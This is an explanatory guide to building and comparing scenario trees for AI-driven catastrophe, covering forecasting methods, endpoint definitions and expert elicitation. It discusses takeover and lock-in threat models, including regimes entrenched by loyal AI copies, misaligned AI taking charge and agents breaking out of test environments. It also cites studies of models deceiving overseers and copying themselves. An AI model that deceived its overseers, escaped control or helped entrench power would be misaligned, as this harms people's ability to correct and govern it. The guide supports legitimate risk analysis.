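# How to build and compare scenario trees from the present to AI-driven catastrophe

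## What a scenario tree is and why people build them for AI

A scenario tree is a diagram of possible futures. It starts from the present and branches wherever an event or decision could go more than one way, so each path through the tree is a different possible history. Military and corporate planners have used scenarios since the 1950s, and risk managers use trees with a probability on each branch. Researchers who study the dangers of artificial intelligence draw on both traditions. They ask how the present could lead to human extinction, permanent disempowerment (humanity's lasting loss of influence over its future, whether or not people survive), or entrenched power (control by a person or small group that others have no realistic way to end).

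### A small tree and its arithmetic

Suppose a village plans a summer fair for Saturday. The organisers have hired a marquee in case it rains. They also worry that if the weather is dry, the farmer who lends the field may want it back for haymaking. A node in their scenario tree is a point where a question about the world gets one of several answers. The first node is the weather, with a 30% chance of rain and a 70% chance of dry weather. On the wet branch, the next node is whether the marquee is up in time (80% yes). On the dry branch, it is whether the farmer leaves the field free (95% yes). A path is one route through the tree, and an endpoint is the outcome where the path stops.

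| Path | Calculation | Probability | Endpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain, marquee up in time | 0.30 × 0.80 | 0.240 | Fair takes place |
| Rain, marquee late | 0.30 × 0.20 | 0.060 | No fair |
| Dry, field free | 0.70 × 0.95 | 0.665 | Fair takes place |
| Dry, farmer needs the field | 0.70 × 0.05 | 0.035 | No fair |

Everything in the table follows from two rules. The probability of a path is the product of the probabilities along it. The probability of an endpoint is the sum of the probabilities of the paths that lead there, provided that those paths exclude one another. The chance of no fair is therefore 0.060 + 0.035, or 9.5%. The probabilities of all four paths add up to 1 because one of the paths must happen. Bishop, Hines and Collins, in *The current state of scenario development*, give the same arithmetic for what they call a probability tree.

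Multiplication works only with conditional probabilities. A conditional probability is the probability of an event on the assumption that another has occurred, and every figure after the weather node is of this kind. Say the marquee is late on 20% of wet Saturdays, because the lorry sticks in the mud, but on only 2% of dry ones. Over all Saturdays it is then late 7.4% of the time. An organiser who multiplied 0.30 by 0.074 would put the chance of rain without a marquee at 2.2%, when it is 6%. In symbols, with the bar read as "given":

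P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

The probabilities of two outcomes can be added only if the outcomes can't both happen. The chance of "rain or a late marquee" is 31.4%, not 30% plus 7.4%, because that sum counts wet Saturdays with a late marquee twice. Paths in a properly drawn tree can't overlap, because any two of them split at a node where they follow different answers to the same question.

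Small risks also build up when the same node recurs. Convergence Analysis, an AI strategy research group, gives the example of a 1% chance of existential catastrophe each year, which comes to about 63% over a century (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

Bishop and colleagues use the term "decision tree" only for a tree whose branches are our own choices. Trees about AI usually mix choices with events, because a government's decision to restrict a model is a choice for that government and an uncertain event for everyone else.

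### Scenarios and forecasts

A scenario is an internally consistent account of how present conditions could lead to a particular future. It is meant to be possible, but not necessarily likely. A forecast is a claim about what will happen, or how probable it is, and later events can count for or against it. For example, "The fair will probably go ahead" is a forecast, while "It rains, the lorry carrying the marquee gets stuck in the gateway, and the committee cancels the fair" is a scenario. Even if that scenario has only a 6% chance of happening, it is useful because it suggests putting the marquee up the day before.

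Scenario planners perhaps agree more on what a scenario is than their reputation suggests. Bishop and colleagues found more than two dozen definitions, but *Defining scenario* (Spaniol, 2018) compared more than 400 full and partial definitions and found a shared vocabulary. *A Comprehensive Scenario Intervention Typology* (Crawford) reports the resulting composite definition, in which a scenario is a possible and plausible story about the future and the external forces at work in it, and belongs to a set of meaningful alternatives. Some scenarios describe only a future state, while others describe how it comes about. A scenario tree needs the second kind, which gives a chain of events.

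Adding an event to a chain never makes the whole chain more probable, because it multiplies the chain's probability by a number no greater than one. If a chain has six steps, and each has an 80% chance given the steps before it, the chain's probability is about 26%.

Adding probabilities to a tree's branches blurs the line between scenario and forecast. Millett (2009) argues in *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios?* that scenarios are forecasts in a broad sense, meaning considered expectations that depend on stated and unstated assumptions. On that view, a tree with probabilities is a forecast of its endpoints built from scenarios, though the two people who did most to establish the method would have objected.

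### Kahn at RAND, Wack at Shell

Herman Kahn developed scenarios in the 1950s at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force. He laid out alternative paths to a nuclear war with the Soviet Union. Millett writes that he did this to persuade the Air Force that different sequences of events could lead to many different outcomes, some of them desirable. In Hudson Institute's *The Use of Scenarios*, Kahn describes a scenario as a hypothetical sequence of events that gives the analyst a feeling for "the branching points dependent upon critical choices". He also describes scenarios as artificial case histories that partly make up for a shortage of real ones. He insisted that scenarios were not predictions and put no probabilities on them.

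Pierre Wack brought the idea into business at the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell. He complained that forecasts go wrong when they matter most. In one of his examples, the median forecast of five prominent American forecasters in the summer of 1981 was that the economy would grow by 2.1% in 1982, but it shrank by 1.8%. *Scenarios* (Wack, 1985) describes an early trial in France that combined two uncertainties, the supply of natural gas (large or small) and the country's oil regime (liberalised or unchanged), into four scenarios. Shell began using the method in 1971, at first as an experiment alongside its existing six-year plans. It extended scenario planning to the central offices and some large national companies in 1972, and recommended it throughout the group in 1973. The first full set also had four scenarios: a surprise-free future, a tripling of the tax that producer governments took,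 economic growth at half the expected rate, and a shift from oil to coal and nuclear energy.

Shell's top managers could not use this set because it gave them a range of numbers and no reason to expect any of them. So Wack's team asked what each oil-producing country wanted. Iran, for instance, had a motive to raise prices instead of output because its reserves would begin to fall within about five years. According to the article, this kind of analysis prepared Shell's management for the oil crisis of 1973, though not for its timing.

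That account comes from the man who ran the exercise, and later retellings have made it neater. Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi (2026) use a version with a war and an embargo in *Polyscene*, and acknowledge that they made up its actors and events, whereas Shell's own scenarios dealt with producer revenues and oil supply. The episode is better evidence that scenarios can change how managers think than that they predict events. Harvard Business Review (2013) likewise held that Shell's method was never really about prediction.

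According to Millett, Kahn's scenarios were sequences that ran from the present to the future, while Wack's were alternative future states, regardless of the steps that led to them. A scenario tree is closer to Kahn's scenarios.

### Working forwards and working backwards

A builder can work forwards from the present or backwards from an outcome. To make an exploratory tree, the builder starts from the present and considers what could follow. For example, a company trains a more capable model, the model passes or fails its safety tests, and the government steps in or doesn't. To work backwards, the builder picks an outcome, such as a small group holding lasting power with the help of AI, and works out what must have happened just before it, repeating this step until the chain reaches today. Futures researchers call this backcasting. Bishop and colleagues describe how John Anderson of NASA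 had engineers imagine a one-day mission to Jupiter, work out what technologies it would have required, and do the same for each technology until they reached research they could begin now.

Kahn drew the same distinction in Hudson Institute's *Choosing a Perspective on the Future*. He thought the two approaches might in principle reach the same results if analysts carried out both rigorously, but they rarely do, so the choice of starting point matters. People who start from the present tend to keep its assumptions and may never reach an extreme outcome. Those who start from a catastrophe will always find a path to it, but because they draw only paths that end badly, readers can't tell from the tree how many others there are. It makes sense to assign probabilities only after adding the branches that lead elsewhere.

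### Five tests of a scenario set

Abdelwahed and colleagues collect the usual criteria, most of them in the wording of the scenario planner Ian Wilson:

- Plausible: the scenario can happen. It need not be likely.
- Internally consistent: its parts do not contradict one another. A path on which one company controls all advanced AI while five rivals sell equally good systems fails here.
- Relevant: it offers specific insight into the decision at hand, so the answer depends on who is deciding.
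- Challenging: it goes against what its audience conventionally expects.
- Differentiated: the members of the set differ in structure. Three paths that vary only the year of the same AI takeover are versions of one base case.

The first four tests apply to each scenario and the fifth to the set. Wack deliberately broke the fourth by including a surprise-free scenario in every set. He thought such scenarios rarely come true, but that managers would reject the whole set if every scenario in it was unfamiliar. In *New outlooks in traceability and consistency of integrated scenarios*, Kosow (2015) treats both traceability and consistency as tests of quality, but concedes that traceability is hard to achieve in practice. A set can pass all of these tests and still leave out what actually happens.

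### Why AI catastrophe invites the method

For most hazards, such as house fires, an analyst can start from a base rate, the frequency of an event among comparable past cases. Convergence Analysis observes that AI catastrophe has no base rate, since there are no past arrivals of transformative AI whose outcomes could be counted. Kahn had the same difficulty with nuclear war. A scenario tree does not remove this difficulty, but it can break a question that has no precedents into smaller ones, some of which do. Analysts have no record of a civilisation losing control of its machines, but they can study how governments have enforced arms agreements and how companies have treated warnings from their own engineers.

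Experts also disagree widely. Convergence Analysis cites a large survey by Katja Grace and colleagues in which AI researchers gave very different answers to the same questions, and their answers changed with the wording. It also cites a Forecasting Research Institute tournament that included subject experts and "superforecasters", people with strong forecasting records. After months of debate, the two groups still disagreed about the risk of extinction from AI. Both the survey and the tournament predate the AI systems of 2026, and opinion may have changed since.

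A single overall probability doesn't show where people disagree. Suppose one person puts the chance of permanent disempowerment at 3% and another puts it at 24% (the numbers are invented). Both think there is a 60% chance that AI systems able to run most of the economy will arrive by 2040, and a 50% chance that, if they do, people will hand them wide authority. But the first person sees a 10% chance that nobody could take that authority back, and the second sees an 80% chance. That node accounts for the whole eightfold difference, so they know to focus their argument there. It is a crux, a premise on which a change of mind would substantially change the conclusion or narrow the disagreement.

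A government that waits to learn whether advanced AI can be controlled before deciding on licensing may find out too late to choose. Convergence Analysis therefore recommends judging a strategy across several plausible futures rather than relying on one, particularly because the forecasting site Metaculus has a worse record on AI than on other subjects. The organization presents scenarios as a complement to forecasting that helps identify which questions are worth forecasting.

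### The charge of false rigour

Critics say, with good reason, that a tree makes speculation look like analysis. Suppose someone sets four nodes in a row at 50% each but would have accepted anything from 30% to 70% for each one. The path's probability comes out at 6.25%. If the errors all run in the same direction, the true product could be as low as 0.8% or as high as 24%, a thirtyfold range that the tree doesn't show.

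Millett reports that planners in the Shell tradition object to the numbers because probabilities suggest a precision that nobody has and distract from the story. Kahn went further. He contrasted a throw of fair dice with a case in which the observer does not know how many dice there are or what counts as winning, and judged that in extreme cases of the second kind even subjective probabilities can be "largely meaningless", except as a description of the people who hold them. Convergence Analysis favours scenarios but has a related doubt about large diagrams. It calls one model of AI risk with 26 linked parameters relatively fragile, because so much preliminary work has to be right and because a simple diagram is unlikely to capture complex and unprecedented dynamics.

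Millett answers that people never treat all scenarios as equal. They drift towards the ones they find most interesting, which tend to match the culture and wishes of their organisation. When they assign probabilities, they have to explain their reasoning, and others can criticise it. He draws on more than 100 projects, most of which used an analytical method that he helped to develop and sold as a consultant, so his evidence is a practitioner's experience rather than the result of a trial. Kahn's exception may be the stronger defence. If a probability at least describes what somebody believes, then a tree is a record of beliefs, and it makes sense to compare two trees even if neither can be trusted as a prediction.

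There is little evidence for or against the effectiveness of scenario planning. *Opening the 'black box' of scenario planning through realist synthesis* (Frith and Tapinos, 2020) found that the literature claims the method is effective but rarely demonstrates this in a robust or standardised way. The European Environment Agency's *Looking back on looking forward* reviews the literature that evaluates scenarios and concludes with areas that such evaluations should focus on to build up evidence.

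Better evidence would be easy to design. To test the charge directly, an experimenter could give one group of readers claims and probabilities in prose, give another group the same material as a tree, and see whether the second group becomes more confident without learning more. To test accuracy, the same forecasters could estimate near-term events both directly and through a tree, then compare the scores once the outcomes are known. If the trees did no better, the critics would be right about the numbers, though a tree might still help two people find the crux of their disagreement. This test can score estimates only for the earlier nodes on the path to extinction, not for extinction itself.

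Another way to test a scenario tree is to check whether it included the events that later happened. Abdelwahed and colleagues used their software to generate scenarios of at most five events each for six countries, starting from the situation on 1 January 2021. Across the scenarios, five of the 15 possible pairs of countries went to war. Three of those pairs had fought by 1 January 2026, and none of the other ten had. The result is encouraging, but the paper appeared after the wars, and hindsight may have influenced the choice of countries. The software also can't generate events that its builders leave out of the model. In a companion exercise on shipping, it missed the rail route that one carrier used across Panama during the drought, because the model contained no railway.

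### The steps in order

1. Define the endpoints and write down the dated facts from which every path begins.
2. Ask stakeholders what they believe and on what premises.
3. Choose the uncertainties that matter and combine them into consistent scenarios.
4. Order the events into branching histories, and look for branches that nobody has listed.
5. Put conditional probabilities on the branches.
6. Compare different people's trees and locate the cruxes.
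7. Test the tree for missing branches and against events.
8. Use it to choose policies and the indicators that would show which branch the world is taking.

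## Defining the endpoints and the starting conditions

A scenario tree's starting conditions are the facts about technology, companies and politics on a given date. If builders leave these or the tree's endpoints vague, nobody can compare their probabilities later, because two estimates may refer to different outcomes or assume different starting conditions.

In its 2022 tournament of 169 experts and superforecasters, the Forecasting Research Institute defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the population below 5,000. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports that the median AI expert gave a 12% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 and a 3% chance of extinction. The median superforecaster gave 2.13% and 0.38%. The experts' figure was 5.6 times the superforecasters' for catastrophe and 7.9 times for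 extinction, but comparing the experts' figure for catastrophe with the superforecasters' figure for extinction would give a 32-fold gap.

### How published definitions differ

Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* points out that a population below 5,000 is not literal extinction. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), a series of public forecasting questions, uses the same threshold, asking whether AI will cause the population to fall below 5,000 before 2100. Under that wording, humanity counts as extinct if 4,000 people are left in 2099 and their descendants repopulate the Earth, but not if 6,000 are left and they die out in 2110. Perhaps no event in recorded history would meet the catastrophe threshold, because the deaths must occur within five years. Genghis Khan's conquests and the Black Death each killed about 20% of humanity, but over decades.

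Other researchers use a far lower threshold for "catastrophic". *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), MIT's survey of 272 AI experts, applies the term to more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, in each case within five years. The tournament's threshold of ten per cent of the population would be about 800 million deaths today, 800 times the survey's figure. The survey's top level also includes "authoritarian lock-in", though according to a footnote its severity may be closer to that of 100 million deaths than one million. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) sets the threshold at several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order.

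Changing the definition of an endpoint can greatly narrow a disagreement. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2023) compared the forecasts of 11 people who were worried about AI with those of 11 sceptics. It defined an existential catastrophe as extinction or "unrecoverable collapse", meaning that the population stays below one million, or world output below $1 trillion a year in 2022 dollars, for at least a million years. The median probability of this happening by 2100 was 20% in the worried group and 0.12% among the sceptics. Both groups also forecast a wider set of outcomes over the next thousand years, including the loss of half the population and a fall in average well-being below 4 out of 10. The median for these was 40% in the worried group and 30% among the sceptics.

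The second question changed both the outcomes and the time horizon, so we can't tell from the figures which change mattered more. The horizon probably had a large effect, because the sceptics spread their probability over the whole thousand years while the worried group put most of theirs before 2100. A follow-up to the 2022 tournament varied only the date, with participants told to assume that AI able to replace human labour cheaply had arrived by 2070. The superforecasters' median probability of human extinction was 1% by 2100 and 3% by 2200, while the experts' rose only from 6% to 7%.

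### Four endpoints that can be told apart

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes three things that a disaster can destroy: people's lives, the capacity to sustain a civilisation, and people's influence over their future. A disaster can destroy any one of these without destroying the others. For example, a large, healthy population may have no say in anything that matters, and the few survivors of a terrible war may still be able to rebuild. The paper leaves open how influence is shared among people, but a scenario tree has to specify this to distinguish the disempowerment of humanity from rule by a few people.

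The endpoints also overlap. For example, humanity loses its influence if it goes extinct, and most people lose theirs under a permanent dictatorship. The builder can add the probabilities of outcomes only if they are mutually exclusive, so cases that fit two descriptions need a rule. One rule is to assign each case to the first row that fits it in the table below.

| Endpoint | Threshold | Time horizon | Test of permanence |
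|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Fewer than 5,000 people alive | Before 2100 | The survivors, if any, cannot sustain a population |
| Irreversible collapse | Fewer than 1 million people alive, or world output below $1 trillion a year in 2022 dollars | Begins before 2100 and lasts 1,000 years | The survivors lack something that rebuilding requires and have no way to regain it |
| Permanent disempowerment | No person or human institution can replace the AI systems that run the economy and armed forces, or change their aims | Begins before 2100 and lasts 1,000 years | Law, shutdown, replacement and force have all ceased to be ways back |
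| Entrenched power | At most 100 people control the government, armed forces and advanced AI of states with over half the world's population, and nobody else can remove or overrule them | Begins before 2100 and lasts 1,000 years | Their control would survive the founders' deaths, revolt, foreign pressure and new technology |

The population and output figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's questions. The figures of 100 people, half of the world's population and 1,000 years are conventions, and a builder may choose others as long as every branch uses the same ones. A path that fits no row has a different endpoint, perhaps a terrible but recoverable disaster.

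Nobody alive today can check what happens over 1,000 or a million years, so the last column is about causes. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that a society that has not recovered from collapse by some date may still recover later, so a claim of permanence needs evidence that the means of recovery are gone. They add that a low estimated chance of recovery does not make a collapse irreversible. The estimate describes someone's uncertainty, not the state of the world that defines the endpoint.

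Disempowerment is the hardest of the four to measure. The collapse thresholds can't measure it, because a world run by AI systems could have a booming economy and billions of well-fed people. Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants in what year they would agree that AI had "displaced humans as the primary force that determines what happens in the future". The worried group's median was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. But some participants might welcome displacement if, for instance, people had chosen to rely on AI advisers and could still dismiss them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* acknowledges that its definition of "AI takeover" may not match people's intuitions about which futures are good or bad.

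For the purposes of the tree, delegating decisions to AI, even very important ones, is disempowerment only when people can no longer take their authority back. Sienicki and Sienicki represent human agency as a number from 0 to 1 but offer no way to measure it, so anyone building a tree has to rely on cruder evidence, such as whether any government or company has recently replaced a system it depended on. The right to switch a system off is weak evidence that people can take back authority if nobody could do without the system for a week.

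The builder also has to say who counts as human. If people's digital or heavily modified descendants count, a future without *Homo sapiens* is not necessarily extinction. Either choice can work, but two builders who choose differently will disagree about extinction even if they expect the same events.

### From severe harm to an endpoint

A pandemic that killed a billion people would be the deadliest event in history, but about seven billion people would survive. An analyst who draws a path from there to extinction must explain why doctors and governments fail to stop the spread, and why remote or well-protected groups die too. For a path to irreversible collapse, the analyst must explain why the survivors never rebuild.

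Sienicki and Sienicki describe such a path as a sequence in which an AI system or its user starts something dangerous, it has real effects, the effects spread, intervention fails, the damage reaches the scale of a civilisation, and survival or recovery fails. Each step needs its own argument. For example, proof that a model can help design a pathogen supports the first step but not the last. Permanent disempowerment can also happen without a disaster, if people hand over authority, their institutions lose the ability to challenge the decisions, and the means of restoring that ability disappear.

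The paper puts both routes into one equation. Let C be a catastrophe on the scale of a civilisation, E any of the endpoints, and Q the probability that humanity avoids all of them after C. Then

P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E without C)

In an invented example, the catastrophe has a 10% chance of happening and a 5% chance of leading to an endpoint if it does, and there is a 2% chance overall of reaching an endpoint without it. The total risk of reaching an endpoint is 0.5% + 2%, or 2.5%. A tree in which every bad path begins with the catastrophe would give 0.5% and miss four-fifths of the risk, while a tree that treated the catastrophe itself as the endpoint would give 10%.

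Dividing the tournament's median forecast for extinction by its median for catastrophe gives a rough estimate of how likely forecasters thought extinction would be after a catastrophe. Assuming every extinction would follow a catastrophe, the estimate is 25% for the experts (3% divided by 12%) and about 18% for the superforecasters. These estimates suggest that the two groups disagreed much more about whether a catastrophe would happen than about whether anyone would survive it. The method is crude because the two medians may come from different people, and because a slow decline could bring the population below 5,000 without killing 10% in any five-year period. The result also fits poorly with the 2023 study, in which Rosenberg and colleagues list the difficulty of killing everyone among the main sources of disagreement.

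The forecasters' arguments deal with these missing steps. Those who doubted extinction said that people would defend themselves, and that millions live so remotely that an AI system would have little reason to make the great effort needed to kill them. Others argued that AI systems might use up resources that people need to survive, or make the Earth uninhabitable as a by-product of something else. In that case, remote populations could die without anyone having to hunt them down.

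### Why entrenched power must outlast its founders

A small group that seizes a government with the help of AI has not yet reached the endpoint of entrenched power. Even rulers whom nobody around them could check have eventually died. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) describes death as a natural brake on any set of values or power structure, because each generation replaces the last and does not fully share its views. Revolts, foreign rivals and new technologies have also upset rulers' plans. A path to entrenched power therefore has to include whatever stops each of these, including death, from ending the group's control.

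Advanced AI could remove several of the threats to a regime's survival. Rulers might live much longer through medicine, or train an AI system to imitate them closely and keep making decisions after they die. Soldiers and officials can change sides, but *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that a regime could save a copy of a perfectly loyal model and keep replacing its AI workforce with fresh copies. A regime could preserve a constitution in the same way, by training an AI system to enforce it, storing copies in several places, and occasionally reloading the original to check that the working versions have not drifted. Foreign rivals are a harder problem, because the regime would have to dominate the world or have very strong defences.

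Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) argues that it would be feasible for institutions of this kind to last for millions of years, but explicitly makes no general claim about how likely anyone is to build them. It also assumes that developers learn to make AI systems pursue the goals they intend. If they never do and keep building more powerful systems, the paper expects that misaligned AI could end up in charge, which is permanent disempowerment. Whether AI systems reliably obey is therefore a node that separates this endpoint from entrenched power, because loyal systems make entrenchment possible and disloyal ones threaten the rulers along with everyone else.

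Under the definition used here, power is entrenched if other people could not end the rulers' control, even if the rulers themselves could change their minds. Forethought rejects a definition of lock-in that depends on whether anyone could leave the locked-in state, because in some of the central cases those in power could change course but never do. The definition used here is harder to apply if a regime designs its future citizens, human or artificial, to approve of it, so that nobody wants to remove it. It seems right to count this as entrenched power, since the rulers have removed both the wish and the means to resist, but the builder should record that decision before drawing any branches.

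### A dated sheet of starting conditions

The sheet of starting conditions needs one fact per row, with the date it was true, its source, and one of three labels. "Measured" means outsiders tested the claim by a published method, or anyone can check it in a public document. "Self-reported" means a company or government made the claim about itself. "Disputed" means competent sources contradict one another. The sheet should leave out opinions about the future, such as the probabilities experts gave in MIT's survey in late 2025, which are estimates for the tree's branches.

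The best way to fill in the capability rows is from a review that also judges the quality of the tests. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) examines 19 studies of properties that could make AI systems hard to control. Three of its authors rated each study on whether it tested the property it claimed to test, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its results would hold outside the laboratory. Their scale runs from "highly implausible" to "highly plausible", with "speculative" for evidence that is too weak or contradictory. The ratings grade the evidence and are not probabilities. For the developers' own rules, *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) summarises several companies' safety policies.

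The sheet below is for a tree begun in October 2026. Its last four rows list only the evidence to look for, and the builder has to fill in the facts before drawing the first branch.

| Subject | Entry | True as of | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception by AI systems | Several independent tests found models deceiving their overseers, mostly under artificial conditions; Uuk and colleagues rate the evidence "weakly plausible" | Mid-2025 | Measured |
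| Ability of AI systems to copy themselves without help | Two studies point in opposite directions; "speculative" | Mid-2025 | Disputed |
| AI systems' awareness of their own situation | Two studies for, the most rigorous one against; the verdict changes with the strictness of the scoring | Mid-2025 | Disputed |
| Developers' rules | Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta address loss of control in their own safety policies, according to Chin and colleagues | 2025 (Meta: 2026) | Self-reported |
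| Law | The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI names four systemic risks: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; harmful manipulation | 2025 | Measured |
| AI's share of AI research | To fill in: the share of what (code, experiments or decisions), over which months, and who did the rating | – | Self-reported unless an outsider checked it |
| Incidents in which agents exceeded their authority | To fill in: what the agent was allowed to do, what it did, whether it reached real targets, and who investigated | – | Depends on the investigator |
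| Control of the leading systems | To fill in: who owns each system, who holds copies of it, and who could order it shut down | – | Measured where public records show it |
| US–China talks | To fill in: any joint text, and each government's account of what it agreed to | – | Disputed where the accounts differ |

When two people compare trees, the labels can help them see why they disagree about a branch. If the branch depends on a self-reported figure, they may disagree only about whether to believe the company. The entry on law needs care because the public text of a rule is good evidence of what it requires, but not of whether anyone enforces it.

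### An endpoint that shifts between branches

This mistake is easy to make with the phrase "loss of control". Uuk and colleagues use it to mean that developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) uses "strict" loss of control for harm that nobody can contain, notably human extinction, and "bounded" loss of control for cases that people could eventually reverse. Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set achievable goals and reliably reach them. By that definition, people can lose control to AI far less capable than a superintelligence, and this has long been possible.

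Suppose a builder thinks there is a 40% chance that AI progress will be fast and a 60% chance that it will be slow (all figures here are invented). On the fast branch, she uses "loss of control" to mean a developer's failure to steer its own system and gives it a 50% chance. On the slow branch, she uses the same words to mean humanity's permanent loss of influence and gives that a 5% chance. The tree then shows a total risk of 0.40 × 0.50 + 0.60 × 0.05, or 23%, and fast progress looks ten times as dangerous as slow progress. But if only one in ten of the steering failures on the fast branch would lead to a permanent loss of influence, the risk of that loss is 5% on both branches and 5% overall, and the tree no longer gives any reason to slow AI down. The builder can catch this error by writing the full definition of each endpoint in its box instead of just the name.

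### Starting conditions already out of date

The first three rows of the sheet show the risk of relying on publication dates. Uuk and colleagues published their review in 2026, but it covers systems only up to mid-2025, which by their own account were already a generation behind. A builder who entered the publication date would start the tree from conditions more than a year old. The row on self-copying, in particular, doesn't show what the newest systems can do.

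Outdated facts also distort a tree's probabilities. Suppose a tree gives a 40% chance that an AI agent will break out of a test environment by 2028, and a 30% chance that governments will require licences for advanced AI if that happens, so the path has a probability of 12%. If such a breakout happened last month, the first event is now certain and the path's probability is 30%, or some other figure if the details of the incident change what governments are likely to do.

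Conditions can also change while people are working on the tree. In the 2023 study, six of the worried participants lowered their estimates of the risk. Three said they did so because policymakers and the public had paid more attention to AI risk since the release of OpenAI's GPT-4. Someone comparing their early and late answers might have attributed this change to the sceptics' arguments instead of the news. To avoid this, everyone should work from a sheet with the same date. When a row changes, they should revisit only the branches that depend on it and record which estimates changed.

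## Eliciting stakeholders' premises

Once the endpoints and starting conditions are written down, the builder needs to know what other people think could happen in between. Elicitation is a structured way of asking them for their conclusions and their premises, the claims they rely on. Two officials who both put the chance of permanent disempowerment at 10% would draw different trees if one expects AI systems to take over the armed forces and the other expects ministries to lose the ability to work without AI.

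### An interview in five steps

McCaslin, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024) published an hour-long interview script in *Conditional Trees*, a Forecasting Research Institute study that also supplied the questions for the Metaculus series of the same name. The procedure below follows their script, with some changes they recommend and a few additions.

1. Choose participants who disagree. Sort the candidates by how soon they expect very capable AI and by how dangerous they think it is, then recruit from all four combinations.
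2. Record the conclusion first. Read out the endpoint's definition and ask for one rough number. "If we do nothing, it's very likely" won't do, because it answers a conditional question that nobody asked.
3. Ask what would have to happen for the conclusion to be true. The participant picks dates that suit her own expectations, lists possible events, and chooses the one that would change her number most. She then says how likely the event is, and what she would think of the endpoint if it happened and if it didn't.
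4. Turn the event into a question that strangers could settle. A separate writer does this after the interview and sends the wording back to the participant for correction.
5. Ask for the conclusion again, and for the reason if it has changed.

Suppose the manager of a benefits office puts the chance of permanent disempowerment at 10%. Her main premise is that offices like hers will come to depend on AI systems that nobody can replace. The writer turns this premise into a question: by the end of 2035, will the national auditor of any country with more than 20 million people report that the government could not pay benefits for a month without its AI system? She gives that a 20% chance, and says such a report would raise her estimate of permanent disempowerment to 30%. Without one, her estimate has to fall to 5%, because 0.20 × 0.30 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 10%. If she says 9% instead, her estimates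 are inconsistent, and the interviewer should ask which of them she trusts least.

McCaslin and colleagues used a looser version of this check in their surveys, requiring only that the probability of the endpoint be no lower than the probability that the event and the endpoint both happen. Their forecasters often broke even this rule at first, and the survey software prompted them to revise their answers.

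Recording the conclusion first gives the interviewer a baseline, but may also tempt the participant to defend that conclusion. With enough participants, the builder can ask half of them for their premises first and see whether their answers differ from the other half's.

The second request for the conclusion should come in the same session. Between July 2023 and the spring of 2024, the superforecasters' average probability of extinction from AI rose from 0.25% to 0.94%. Two of the seven who answered the later survey had raised their estimates, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. McCaslin and colleagues could not tell whether the two had changed their minds because of the news or because they had thought through 16 combinations of events. The researchers could have separated these effects by asking again at the end of each session.

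### The conditional-trees study

The institute ran the study from May 2022 to October 2023. Its staff interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, and offered $1,000 to anyone whose interview produced one of the most valuable questions. Each participant first gave a probability of extinction from AI by 2100, with extinction defined by the 5,000-person threshold. The participant then named events, each at least 10% likely, that would raise this probability at three successive dates. The interviewers started with 2030, 2050 and 2070, but those dates worked so poorly for people who expected fast progress that participants soon began to choose their own.

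The result was 75 questions, and writing them changed some of the premises. One expert described a "warning shot" in which AI systems deny many people control over their lives in some administrative domain, and the response is inadequate. The finished question resolves yes if any of five conditions is met by 2030. For example, AI systems in one country could keep 1% of the population from some of their money for a year, or stop 5% of voters from taking part in a national election. These thresholds are clear, but the question no longer requires an inadequate response. A bank's overly strict fraud filter could also meet the condition about money without resembling what the expert feared.

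Other questions keep the expert's premise but rely on a named person to judge whether it has come true. For one expert, who expected "advanced, planning, strategically-aware AI", the question was whether Joe Carlsmith, the philosopher who defined the term, would say he was at least 90% confident that such a system existed. Anyone can check what Carlsmith says, but participants have to forecast his opinion as well as the technology.

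### Value of information

To rank the questions, McCaslin and colleagues measured how much each person expected the answer to change their view of the endpoint. Write U for the endpoint and c for the event. When a probability moves from p to q, the Kullback–Leibler divergence gives the size of the move:

D(q, p) = q × log(q/p) + (1 − q) × log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

It is zero if the probability stays put. The value of information is the average move, weighted by how likely each answer is:

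VOI = P(c) × D(P(U | c), P(U)) + P(not c) × D(P(U | not c), P(U))

Someone who is already almost certain about U has little left to learn, so the study divides the result by the most that person could gain, which is the value of learning U itself:

Maximum = −P(U) × log P(U) − (1 − P(U)) × log(1 − P(U))

With logarithms to base 2, the benefits manager's figures give D(0.30, 0.10) = 0.222 and D(0.05, 0.10) = 0.024. The value of her question is 0.20 × 0.222 + 0.80 × 0.024, or about 0.064. The maximum possible value is 0.469, so she expects the auditor's report to settle 13.6% of her uncertainty. A more dramatic event might raise her probability for the conclusion to 60%, but if she gave that event only a 1% chance, she would expect the question to settle just 2.4%. Interviewees in the study tended to propose dramatic, improbable events, and the interviewers suspected that their own technique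 had encouraged this.

### What the ratings showed

Rating all 75 questions carefully would have taken too long. After a quick screening, eight superforecasters rated most of the remaining questions, spending about 20 minutes on each. Eleven experts rated a few apiece, so each question received four to six expert ratings. The superforecasters also rated ten popular AI questions from Metaculus and the prediction market Manifold. The table gives the average share of the maximum value for some of these questions.

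| Question | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| By 2050, AI kills over a million people, which nobody intended, and the response barely reduces the risk of a repeat | 6.34% | Not asked |
| By 2030, AI systems shut many people out of their money, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| By 2050, developers try to disable an expensive AI system that has sought power | 1.59% | 3.00% |
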